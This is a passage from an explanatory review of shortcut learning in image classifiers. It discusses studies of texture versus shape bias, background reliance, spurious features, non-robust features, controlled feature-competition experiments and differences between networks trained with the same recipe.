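Other choices mattered less. Replacing convolution with attention, which weighs parts of the picture by their content and position, left the shape bias about the same (20.2%, against 23.2% for the comparison network). SimCLR, a method that trains without labels, reached 37.0%, but the lack of labels does not explain the higher figure, since a network trained with labels and the same picture alterations reached 40.4%. Hermann and colleagues conclude that the statistics of the training data matter most. In experiments where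 they controlled the training data, they also found that networks can learn to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture when the labels call for it.

These results fit the generalisation framing better than the limitation framing. The same network design classifies images mostly by texture or mostly by shape, depending on which parts of the photographs developers train it on. So texture bias comes partly from a cropping routine that developers adopted because it raises accuracy.

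### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make three objections to the cue-conflict pictures:

- The "texture" contains more than texture. It brings along colours and pieces of outline, so a picture with a chair texture may contain recognisable parts of chairs.
- Style transfer paints the texture over the background as well as the object. More of the picture therefore indicates the texture category than the shape category.
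- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

The control with cut-out textures supports the second objection, because the networks' texture bias shrank when the texture was confined to the object. The third objection is harder to assess. People kept choosing shapes even when told to choose textures, which suggests a strong habit, but they were still using the same icons.

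Instead of putting cues in conflict, Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories. To suppress global shape, they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. To suppress local shape, meaning the parts of an object, they used a 6-by-6 grid. To suppress texture, they applied a filter that smooths fine detail but mostly keeps edges, and they removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written category names instead of icons. Each figure below is the accuracy on altered pictures divided by the accuracy on the originals.

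| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy when small pieces of the pictures were shuffled. Each piece keeps its texture, so a network that relied only on texture should have lost little. Training the same design for longer, with more varied picture alterations, recovered much of the loss. Newer training did not help every network, though. EfficientNet kept only 24% of its accuracy without local shape, and MobileNetV3 kept 22%. CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, came closest to people.

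Shuffling also adds a grid of false edges. To measure the effect of these edges, Burgert and colleagues drew the grid lines from a shuffled picture onto the unshuffled original. With an 8-by-8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% on unshuffled pictures with the lines added and 7% on shuffled pictures. Shuffling clearly lowers accuracy, but the lines alone also lower it a lot, so the 28% in the table probably overstates how much the network needs local shape. The texture filter leaves some texture behind, so its result probably understates how much the network needs texture.

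### Preferring a cue and depending on it

The two experiments measure different things, so both results can be correct. Cue conflict tests which cue the network prefers when the two disagree, while suppression tests how much the network relies on a cue by measuring the accuracy it loses when that cue is missing.

Suppose a network adds up points for each category and needs one point to get a cat right. In an ordinary photograph, the cat's texture contributes three points and its shape two. If a picture combines a cat's shape with an elephant's texture, and the elephant texture is also worth three points, the network will answer "elephant" every time. But if the texture is erased from an ordinary photograph of a cat, the network will still answer "cat", because the shape is worth two points. The network prefers texture but doesn't rely on it. Reliance is the relevant measure for a developer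 worried that a cue might disappear. Preference matters more if the cue might suggest the wrong category, as with a cow on a beach or a COVID-19 marker on a healthy patient's scan.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, and they note that it can contain small shapes, as a picture of many bottles does. Burgert and colleagues would count the outline of each bottle as local shape. A network that relies on small, distinctive fragments and very little on how they fit together would therefore look texture-biased in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment and dependent on local shape in Burgert and colleagues'.

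The two titles contradict each other, but Burgert and colleagues argue partly against a claim that Geirhos and colleagues did not make. The claim is that texture bias is inherent to convolutional networks, and Geirhos and colleagues had already attributed the bias to ImageNet. The suppression experiments in other fields also support the view that training data matters. Networks trained on satellite and aerial pictures relied more on texture than networks trained on everyday photographs, and networks trained on medical images relied more on colour.

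### Are the two alterations equally strong?

In a direct reply, *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argued that shuffling a picture might destroy more information than smoothing it does. If so, a larger loss of accuracy after shuffling is weak evidence about which cue the network needs.

They therefore tried to put both kinds of damage on one scale. They described each picture by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements, independent of any of the networks under test, and calculated how well these separate the 16 categories:

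J = (spread between categories) / (spread within categories)

damage = 1 − J(altered pictures) / J(original pictures)

Zero damage means the categories are as easy to separate as before. Jiang and colleagues then compared blurred pictures with shape-warped pictures at similar levels of damage. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy on the blurred ones, which suggests they relied more on texture than shape.

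But this experiment changed the alterations as well as the scale, using warping instead of shuffling and a plain blur instead of the edge-preserving filter. Blur also weakens outlines. By one of the paper's measures, the correlation of brightness gradients, blurred pictures kept only 57% of their shape information. In a preliminary comparison, before the alterations were matched for damage, four of the five networks already did worse on blurred pictures than on warped ones. The new alterations may therefore explain much of the reversal. The objection that the original comparison was uncalibrated still holds, but the evidence that texture matters more is weak.

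Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found more problems with the original conflict pictures. In one study, 88 people agreed fairly well about the shapes (0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) but poorly about the textures (0.29). The shape-bias formula also doesn't measure how well a network recognises either cue, so a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. Restricting the answers to a few categories can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. When convolutional networks could choose from all their categories, they identified the shape in only 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%.

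Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows each cue separately. It has 6,000 pictures from 20 categories, half of them easy to recognise by shape and half by texture. The score for each cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct label in the network's list of guesses, so a correct label in second place earns a half. A standard ResNet-50's texture score made up 0.49 of the sum of its two scores, compared with 0.77 on the old pictures.

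That supports Burgert and colleagues to some extent, but the even balance may partly reflect the choice of categories, since Kim and colleagues selected ten that suit shape and ten that suit texture. They also validated the benchmark by checking that it matched their expectations about which training methods increase shape preference. Those expectations are disputed, which makes the validation less convincing.

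The safest conclusion, which is narrower than either paper's title, is that convolutional networks with the standard ImageNet training of the 2010s often relied on local patterns where people relied on the whole shape, and that changes to training reduced the difference considerably. Researchers have not settled whether those patterns are mostly texture or mostly small pieces of shape.

### Swapping the background

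Backgrounds are easier to separate from objects than textures are from shapes. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped ImageNet pictures into nine broad categories, including dog, bird, vehicle and fish, with 450 test pictures in each. They cut out the objects and made several versions of every picture.

The comparison that matters most is between two of these versions. In one, the object appears on a background from another picture of the same category, such as a fish on a different fish's background. In the other, the background comes from a category chosen at random. Both versions contain the rough edges that cutting and pasting leaves behind, so the difference in accuracy isolates the information in the background:

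background gap = accuracy with same-category backgrounds − accuracy with random backgrounds

The gap was 6 to 14 percentage points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine categories. Xiao and colleagues tested whether ImageNet's finer categories or larger number of pictures explained the smaller gap, and found no evidence for either.

Networks could often classify pictures from the background alone. Those trained on pictures with the object removed were right about 40–50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. They did about as well on the original pictures, even though they had not seen the objects in training.

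The paper's most quoted figure, that 87.5% of objects can be misclassified because of their background, is a worst case. For each of those objects, a search through the available backgrounds found at least one that made the network answer with the background's category. Any single background fooled the network on far fewer objects, though the most effective insect background still made a network answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects. The background gap is a better guide to the effect of an ordinary background swap.

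Xiao and colleagues also report that networks need the background to classify about 35% of pictures correctly. They counted a picture if the network classified the original correctly but failed when the object appeared on a random background. The figure may be too high, because a random background can mislead a network that could have classified the object alone. Plain backgrounds avoid that problem but look unnatural. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses three of them (black, white and random noise with a natural mix of coarse and fine detail), which makes it possible to check whether a result depends on the choice of background.

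More accurate networks tended to do better on images with swapped backgrounds, but they were also better at classifying images from the background alone. So a network can become better at using a shortcut feature and less easily misled by it. This is another case where preference and reliance differ. It complicates the idea that using the background is a defect that progress will remove, as does the fact that people also use context to recognise objects.

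### Unedited pictures that fool classifiers

Every edit to a picture leaves traces, and a sceptic can always blame those for a model's failure. One way to avoid this objection is to search for real, unaltered photographs that cause the same failures. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected such photographs in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They named the collection after adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make a model fail.

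To build the dataset, ImageNet-A, they downloaded photographs of 200 ImageNet categories from websites such as iNaturalist and Flickr. They discarded every picture that either of two ResNet-50 networks classified correctly in any of ten crops, and any for which one of the networks gave the correct category more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often the same misclassification could appear and checked the remaining pictures by hand. The number of dragonfly photographs fell from 81,413 to 8,925 after the first filter, to 1,452 after the second, and to 80 after the manual check. The full dataset has 7,500 pictures.

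DenseNet-121, which was not used to filter the pictures, classified about 2% of the ImageNet-A pictures correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on normal pictures of the same 200 categories, and the researchers estimate that people score about 90% on ImageNet-A.

The 2% figure shows that different networks fail on the same pictures. This would be surprising if their mistakes were random, and it suggests that they learned similar rules from the same data. The figure does not estimate how often networks fail in the world, because the researchers kept only pictures that had been misclassified. Even among the dragonfly photographs, where some user labels may have been wrong, the first filter removed about 89%.

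The dataset is less informative about what those rules are. After looking through tens of thousands of candidates, Hendrycks and colleagues describe networks that associate hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels and wood with nails. They support these observations with heat maps but do not test them by adding or removing the cue. Many pictures in ImageNet-A are also hard for other reasons, such as unusual poses or cluttered scenes, so a low score is not a measure of shortcut use.

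### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

A more systematic search also found the hummingbird feeder. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues searched all 1,000 ImageNet categories for features that are enough to trigger a category when the object itself is absent, which they call harmful spurious features.

They distinguish two ways this can happen. A network may apply a category's label to an image that contains only a feature associated with that category, as when it labels an empty bird feeder "hummingbird". Or two categories may share a feature that is more common in one of them. Jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats in the training set, so networks label many fountains "fireboat".

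The search starts from the score that a network computes for a category, which is a weighted sum of its internal features. Neuhaus and colleagues took the weighted features of all training pictures in one category and used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the main directions in which they vary. The score f_k(x) for category k then splits into one contribution per direction:

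f_k(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + constant

A direction with high values for one group of pictures often corresponds to something those pictures share. For hummingbirds, the second direction corresponded to the feeder, which is visible in about 15% of the training pictures.

For each category, a person inspected ten directions. They looked at the training pictures with the highest values for each direction and at an artificial picture that the researchers generated to maximise that value. If the artificial picture showed a feeder and no bird, the direction was suspect. The inspection took about 45 seconds per category and 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 harmful features remained, in 230 of the 1,000 categories.

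To confirm the spurious features, the researchers collected real photographs that contained each feature without the object. Their dataset, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of 100 features. The score is the AUC for distinguishing pictures of the object from pictures with only the feature. A network that ignored the feature would score close to 1.

| | Trained on ImageNet only | First trained on a larger version with about 21,000 categories |
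|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 |

The larger version has separate categories for some of the features, including bird feeders and eucalyptus (the shortcut for koalas). Training on it therefore rewards a network for telling these features apart from the animals, but the problem did not disappear.

These scores are somewhat pessimistic, because a photograph entered the dataset only if at least two of four classifiers got it wrong. The count of 322 could be too high or too low, because it depends on the judgement of two people and on a single network, and it covers only ten directions per category. The photographs themselves are still persuasive evidence. Some show bees on a feeder, and networks label them "hummingbird" although "bee" is also an ImageNet category.

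An ordinary test set contains few empty feeders, so a network that labels them as hummingbirds loses almost no accuracy. Relying on the feeder may even improve its accuracy when the bird is small or partly hidden.

### Patterns that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) showed that networks learn not only from visible cues such as feeders and textures, but also from patterns that people do not notice.

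A change too small to see can make a network misclassify almost any picture. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether this happens because the network responds to meaningless noise. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. For each training picture, they chose a category at random and used an existing network to calculate a tiny change that would make that network choose that category. They then labelled the changed picture with that category, so a picture that still looked exactly like a dog might be labelled "cat".

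A new network trained only on the resulting photographs got 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test pictures right, where guessing would give 10%. To a person, the labels on the training photographs look random, and there is nothing to learn from them. The tiny changes must have contained patterns that also occur in normal photographs of cats and help to identify them.

In a second version, the researchers moved each category to the next one in a fixed order instead of choosing the new category at random, so the visible features consistently predicted the wrong label. A network that learned from those features would have got nearly every ordinary test picture wrong. The new network got 43.7% right, so the invisible patterns often outweighed the visible ones.

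According to *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021), the finding shows that adversarial examples are a by-product of "non-robust features" in the data, which are features that predict the label but can be reversed by a small change. The paper also calls the cause of adversarial examples an open question and lists other explanations. The experiment shows that some of the tiny changes that create adversarial examples contain useful patterns, but others could be noise.

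Calling such a feature an error is therefore misleading in one respect, because the patterns do predict the label on new photographs from the same source, and standard training optimizes only for that. People might use these patterns too if they could see them. If there is a mistake, it is expecting a network to use the same features as people when the training objective doesn't require it.

But a feature can be predictive and still be a poor one to rely on. An attacker can reverse an invisible pattern without anyone noticing, just as a marker on an X-ray can mean the opposite at a new hospital.

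## Experiments that make two features compete

A network trained on photographs may rely on the background because the background predicts the label well, or because it is easier to extract than the object. These explanations are hard to separate using photographs alone. Researchers can separate them by building training data in which they control how often each feature matches the label and how hard it is to extract. They then test the network on conflict examples, where the two features indicate different labels, or on examples where one feature is random.

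### Easy features against harder ones

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, drew 100,000 pictures, 100 for every combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. In some training sets, two of these properties always went together (every triangle might be red, for instance), so a network could learn the labels from either one. After training the networks, they used probes to read each feature from the activations. In both AlexNet and ResNet-50, colour was easier to read than shape when those two went together, and shape was easier to read than texture.

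The order was the same in untrained networks, whose weights were random. Colour could be decoded perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. Probing a network before training may therefore show which of two equally reliable features it will favour.

Hermann and Lampinen's networks preferred shape to texture, but researchers found the reverse in ImageNet networks, so the preference cannot be a fixed property of convolutional networks. It depends on how the pictures present each feature and on how the networks are trained. For example, Hermann and Lampinen did not crop their pictures, and random cropping is one of the training choices that push ImageNet networks towards texture.

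Probes show what information a network contains, but they are weaker evidence of what its answers depend on. To test behaviour, Hermann and Lampinen switched from pictures to strings of 32 zeros and ones. The first half of each string held an easy feature, which a single layer of weights can extract. The second half held a hard feature that requires an XOR computation, where only combinations of inputs correlate with the answer. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy one matched it from 50% to 100%. To measure reliance on one feature, they tested the network on strings where the other was uninformative.

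When the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the hard feature. This lowered its accuracy, because the hard feature alone would have been right more often. However, the training set had only 256 strings, and *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) reports that the feature a network mainly relies on can change as the training set grows. The size at which it changes depends on how predictive and how complex the competing features are.

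Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found a more extreme preference. They placed a handwritten digit above a small photograph, so that one class always showed a 0 with a car and the other a 1 with a truck. At test time they replaced either the digits or the photographs with ones from randomly chosen pictures. Replacing the photographs had essentially no effect on any of the four convolutional networks they tried, including ResNet-50, but replacing the digits reduced the networks to guessing.

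The networks could learn to classify the photographs. GoogLeNet, one of the four, scored 95.4% at telling cars from trucks without the digits. But a network that can already label every picture from the digit gains little by also learning the photograph, so this experiment shows only what happens when the easy feature is at least as reliable as the hard one.

A second experiment made the easy feature less reliable. Each example was a list of 50 numbers. Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces needed in a boundary that separates the classes as well as possible. For one of the numbers, a single cut-off point was enough, but it classified only 95% of examples correctly. Each of the other 49 determined the label perfectly, but a classifier needed six cut-off points to use it because the two classes alternated in seven bands along its range.

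Small fully connected networks scored 94% to 95% on new examples, but only 50% when the researchers randomised the simple feature. When the researchers removed that feature from the data, the same networks learned the others and scored 100%, so including it had raised the error rate from zero to about 5%. With the simple feature included, the networks scored at least 98% on the training set, which is more than that feature alone allows, so they had probably memorised many of the exceptions without learning any of the 49 better features.

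This is worse than the usual shortcut, which does no harm until the data change. Shah and colleagues tried many combinations of learning rate, batch size and other settings, and none fixed the problem, though they note that some variant of the training algorithm might. They conjecture that their results are relevant more widely, and in particular that the shortcut features in real photographs are simple in their sense of the word.

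### Which of several cues wins

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, extended the design to several cues at once. ("DNN" is short for deep neural network.) They borrowed the idea from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which psychologists ask people to sort cards without telling them whether to go by colour, shape or number. In the machine version, all the cues change together during training. With three labels, for example, every picture with label 1 might show a small white square, and every picture with label 2 a medium-sized red ellipse. The test set contains every combination, and the researchers score the same answers once for each cue:

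accuracy for cue k = average, over all combinations, of Pr[network's answer = the label that cue k indicates]

A network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour. With three labels, it scores 33.3% for each other cue, because each one indicates the same label as colour in a third of the combinations. No network can score 100% for two cues.

The researchers trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which splits a picture into patches and learns how to combine them. The training pictures showed simple figures that varied in colour, size, shape and orientation. All three networks scored close to 100% for colour. The convolutional network also learned a little about size, shape and orientation, in descending order. The ranking was stable over ten runs with different random starting weights. When the researchers left out colour as a competing feature,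 size ranked first.

To test whether simplicity could explain the ranking, Scimeca and colleagues needed a measure of simplicity that did not depend on the ranking itself. The theoretical measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, but no algorithm can compute it in general. They instead looked for the smallest convolutional network that could learn each cue with less than 1% training error. Colour required about 1,200 adjustable weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. For orientation, even their largest network, which had 273,000 weights, did not get below that error.

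This order matches the order of preference. But four cues have only 24 possible orders, so the match could be due to chance. The measure also uses the same family of networks as one of the three in the experiment, so it may capture what is simple for a convolutional network more than what is simple in general.

On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then on gender, then on age. Scimeca and colleagues connect this to the preference for colour and conclude that networks tend to rely on skin colour. But they did not vary skin colour separately, so other visible differences between the groups could have contributed. The three cues together also did not fully explain the networks' perfect accuracy on pictures like those in training. This suggests that the networks used at least one other cue that nobody had labelled, which can happen with real photographs because researchers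 can balance only the features they know about.

Network design matters more in some other experiments. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) compares transformers with fully connected networks on strings of bits, where larger features are harder to extract. The transformers were more sensitive to a feature's size and less sensitive to how reliably it predicted the label. A ranking of features that holds across three network designs on simple figures may therefore change when the features are more evenly matched.

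### Separating predictivity from availability

In most of these experiments the easy feature was easy for several reasons at once. The experiments in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* use a recipe for artificial data that controls predictivity and availability independently. Each example starts with a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers. The number z_s is the shortcut feature and z_c the core feature. Both come from bell curves with a variance of 1, centred on y·μ_s and y·μ_c, so a positive value suggests the label +1 and a negative value the label −1. The predictivity of feature i is the chance that its sign matches the label:

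ρ_i = Pr[y = sign(z_i)]

Increasing μ_i moves the two bell curves further apart, which raises the predictivity. In the main experiments, the core feature's predictivity is 0.9 and the shortcut feature's is no higher. Within each class, the values of the two features have a correlation of 0.6.

The network never receives z_s and z_c directly. The recipe first turns each of them into a list of 100 numbers by multiplying it by a random direction w_i and a scaling factor α_i, and then adds the two lists:

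x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

The researchers manipulate availability in two ways:

- **Amplification** is the factor α_i. With α_s/α_c = 64, the shortcut feature is 64 times as large in the input as the core feature. This adds no information about the label, since a classifier could simply divide by 64.
- **Nesting** passes a feature through a number of random network layers before it enters the input. The feature is still recoverable, but a model has to undo every layer to get it back.

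Some use of the shortcut feature is perfectly sensible, because two imperfect clues are usually better than one. For instance, if ρ_s is 0.85, the best possible classifier gives the shortcut feature about 40% as much weight as the core feature. The paper therefore compares each network with that optimal classifier. The test points form a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c, and a model's reliance on the shortcut feature is

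reliance = (2/n) · ( |Σ ŷ_i · sign(z_s,i)| − |Σ ŷ_i · sign(z_c,i)| )

where n is the number of test points and ŷ_i is the model's answer, 0 or 1. The score is +1 for a model that uses only the shortcut feature, −1 for one that uses only the core feature, and 0 for one that uses both equally. Shortcut bias is the difference from the ideal:

shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

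A positive value means that the model relies on the shortcut feature more than the feature's predictivity justifies. The measure improves on a plain conflict test, which would count even the optimal classifier's errors on conflict examples as a fault.

When the two features were equally predictive, an eight-layer network relied more on the amplified one. When the shortcut feature was amplified enough, the network relied more on it even when the core feature was more predictive. Networks also relied more on a feature directly present in the input than on one nested under several layers.

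The bias also depended on the network, growing with depth when the data stayed the same. Replacing the hidden layers' nonlinear functions with linear ones mostly removed it, while a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it. The paper also proves a version of this contrast for simplified two-layer networks. Networks need depth and nonlinearity to recognise complicated objects, so a developer can't simply give them up to avoid shortcuts.

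The researchers then turned the two hidden numbers into pictures. The shortcut feature set the colour of a circle and the core feature the colour of a square, and both shapes appeared at random positions without overlapping. The researchers varied availability by changing the size of the circle, which covered between one and five times as many pixels as the square. A ResNet-18 trained on these pictures relied more on the circle's colour when the circle was larger. When the circle had four times the square's area, the network relied more on the circle's colour than the square's, even when the circle's colour was less predictive. Size alone could therefore explain part of the reliance on backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does.

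### How a shortcut slows the learning of the core feature

Final scores do not show whether a network has ignored the core feature or merely not learned it yet. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, tracked learning over time. Their inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. The core feature is a function of some positions in the string and always gives the correct label, while the shortcut feature is a simpler function of other positions. In the main case both are parities, meaning each depends on whether the number of −1s in its positions is odd or even. A parity over more positions takes longer to learn, which let the researchers set each feature's difficulty precisely. A number λ sets how often the two features agree, from 0.5 (no correlation) upwards.

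Researchers trained a small network on a constant supply of fresh examples and measured how long it took to learn the core feature almost perfectly. Simpler shortcut features delayed it more, but even a shortcut feature nearly as complex as the core feature caused some delay. The strength of the correlation, λ, made little difference until it passed a threshold, after which training time rose steeply. Even with λ at 0.99, the network eventually learned the core feature completely.

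A calculation in the paper explains much of the delay. Training changes the weights in proportion to how wrong the network still is. Suppose one part of the network has learned to make the best possible use of the shortcut feature. It then gives the shortcut's label a probability of λ. On the examples where the features agree, a fraction λ of the total, the remaining error is only 1 − λ. On the conflict examples, a fraction 1 − λ, the error is λ. The average error is therefore

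λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ)

Without the shortcut, an untrained network gives each label a probability of one half, and its average error is 1/2. The push towards the core feature is therefore 4λ(1 − λ) times as strong as it would be without the correlation:

| How often the two features agree (λ) | Strength of the push towards the core feature |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 36% |
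| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 4% |

A network that already classifies most examples correctly gets little further training signal, and half of that signal comes from the rare examples where the two features conflict.

This seems to contradict Shah and colleagues, whose networks never learned the better features. The results may differ because Shah and colleagues used a fixed training set, so a network could remove the remaining error by memorising the exceptions. A network trained on fresh examples cannot do this and can reduce the error further only by learning the core feature. Qiu and colleagues also found that when data were limited, slower learning of the core feature led to worse performance.

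Networks don't always learn the easier feature first. When Qiu and colleagues repeated the experiment with "staircase" functions, which a network can learn one step at a time, the network learned parts of the core and shortcut features at the same time. This matters for some methods of removing shortcuts, which stop training early on the assumption that the network has learned only the shortcut by then.

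### From artificial data to photographs

An experiment on artificial data can show that a feature's availability causes a network to rely on it, because researchers can vary availability while keeping everything else the same. Such experiments can also show that shortcuts require neither bad data nor a lack of capacity, since networks take them even when the training set contains a perfectly reliable alternative that they are able to learn.

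The size of the effect in natural images is harder to infer, because the researchers chose the amplification of 64 and no one knows the corresponding number for the water behind a duck. Artificial features are also separate by design, whereas a bird and its background share colours, lighting and outlines. Qiu and colleagues list this separation as a limitation of their data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes measures of predictivity and availability for realistic datasets. It estimates a feature's availability from how closely labels based on that feature match the patterns a network learns fastest.

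*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* takes a more direct approach in its Waterbirds and CelebA tests. For Waterbirds, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 on 1,200 pictures in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on pictures where bird and background agreed and fell sharply where they conflicted. The optimal classifier's accuracy changed far less. The pattern was similar for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the core feature was whether someone had labelled the face attractive and the shortcut feature was whether the person was smiling.

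The paper concludes that the background is more available than the bird. That is probably right, but comparing a network with an optimal classifier is harder here than with artificial data. A network trained from scratch on 1,200 photographs may recognise birds poorly. Suppose it can identify the type of bird in only 80% of pictures, while the background matches the label in 90%. The network would then be more accurate if it relied on the background. An optimal classifier that is given the bird's type does not have this problem. Some of the apparent bias could therefore be a reasonable response to poor bird recognition, which more training data might improve.

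Stronger evidence comes from pictures in which researchers made the background less available. Networks relied more on the bird when the background was converted to greyscale, blurred, overlaid with noise or partly removed. Enlarging the bird had the same effect, but it also makes the bird easier to recognise. The greyscale test avoids that complication because it leaves the bird unchanged, and lakes still appear with waterbirds as often as before.

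A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet responded to the same changes, but the pretraining helped. This limits how far results from small networks trained from scratch apply in practice, because developers usually start with a network already trained on millions of images.

### People trained on the same pictures

Comparisons between networks and people are often unfair, because people have looked at objects all their lives and networks have only been trained on a dataset. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, reduced this difference by teaching both to recognise objects that were new to them. The objects were figures made of small coloured patches, arranged into five segments. They belonged to five categories, so guessing would give 20% accuracy.

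Each category had its own overall shape and a second distinguishing feature. Depending on the experiment, the second feature was a patch of a particular colour in a particular place, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure. Twenty-five people took part in each experiment. The test figures had both features in agreement, the two in conflict, only the shape, or only the second feature.

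When both features were perfectly predictive, people relied on shape in three of the four experiments. When they saw only the second feature, they scored between 20% and 24%, no better than guessing. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet favoured the second feature in all four experiments.

The researchers then made shape less reliable by including it in only 80% of the training figures, while the second feature was in all of them. The network came to depend almost entirely on the second feature. In the same three experiments, people kept relying on shape and learned nothing about the more predictive feature. Only the colour of the whole figure could compete with shape. Thirteen of the 25 people relied on colour when the two were equally predictive, and 18 of 25 did when colour was the better predictor.

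To test whether people had missed the single patch because they had not thought to look for it, Malhotra and colleagues removed the shapes altogether. People learned the overall colour almost perfectly (98.7%) and the patch size to some extent (52.4%), but they stayed at chance for the segment colour and the single patch. In a further experiment, the researchers told people which feature to look for, showed them each figure for three seconds instead of one, and offered a larger bonus. People still performed at chance on segment colour and patch location. The network learned all four features easily.

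Earlier training did not make the network behave like people. The researchers repeated the experiment with a network trained on ImageNet pictures restyled as paintings, which gives it a strong preference for shape. It still switched to the second feature when that was more predictive, even when they retrained only the last of its 50 layers. A preference for shape learned from one dataset may therefore disappear when a developer retrains the network on another.

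Malhotra and colleagues suggest that limits on memory and attention explain why people ignored the local features. They acknowledge that they could not control every difference between the two setups. For example, a network can go over its training set many times and does not forget which of five colours belonged to which category.

People's behaviour here looks a lot like a shortcut. They chose a less predictive feature over a more predictive one because it was easier for them to use, as networks do in the availability experiments, although the features that are easy for people differ from those that are easy for networks. This fits the generalisation framing well. It is harder to reconcile with the view that relying on shape shows understanding and relying on a patch shows a defect, since the patch predicted the category better in these figures.

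### The same recipe can produce different rules

D'Amour and colleagues tested how consistently networks with the same design and training data learn the same rule, as they always would if availability decided everything. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices during training. They then compared the networks on ordinary test pictures and on harder ones.

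| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Strongly pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| ObjectNet (familiar objects in unusual positions and settings) | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The networks differed more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on the ordinary test did not reliably predict which networks would cope best, so a developer could not have relied on test scores to choose among the 50. Two of the networks gave different answers on about half of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with a quarter of the ordinary pictures from the same categories.

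Larger models trained on far more data had the same problem. Thirty copies of one such model averaged 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet with the same very small spread, but on low-contrast images the standard deviation of their accuracy was 1.9 points.

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in medical models. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more in performance on pictures from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Ten networks for skin conditions varied in accuracy from one skin type to another, although for most skin types the variation could be due to small samples.

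An epidemic model in the same paper shows how the ambiguity arises. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early case numbers can therefore be used to estimate this difference, but not β and D separately. The rate is 0.2 both when β = 0.4 and D = 5 and when β = 0.3 and D = 10. These two pairs of values fit the early data equally well but predict different epidemics later. In the paper's simulations, the fitting procedure's starting value for D determined which pair it found.

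The image results do not show which rule each network learned, because pixelation damages many features at once and a network can handle it badly without using a shortcut. The clearest evidence that models differ in the shortcuts they learn comes from the paper's text models, which varied widely in how much they relied on gender stereotypes.

Scimeca and colleagues, however, found the same ranking of cues in all ten runs. A plausible explanation is that chance matters more when the competing features are about equally available. Colour is so much easier to extract than orientation that no random seed is likely to reverse their order, but many ImageNet features are probably much closer in difficulty. Hermann and Lampinen's results fit this explanation. Networks that learned the easy feature had similar internal activations from run to run, while networks that had to learn the hard one varied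 more.

D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish this ambiguity from cases where the training data favour the shortcut. The ink marks on skin-cancer images can be such a case, because the doctor who made them may have known something that the image does not show. The most accurate model then has to use the ink, so training more copies and picking the best will not help. Where the bird alone is enough to determine the label, a model that does not use the background can be just as accurate on the standard test, but the developer needs a further test, such as a set of conflict examples, to find it.

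## Theory: why training favours one feature

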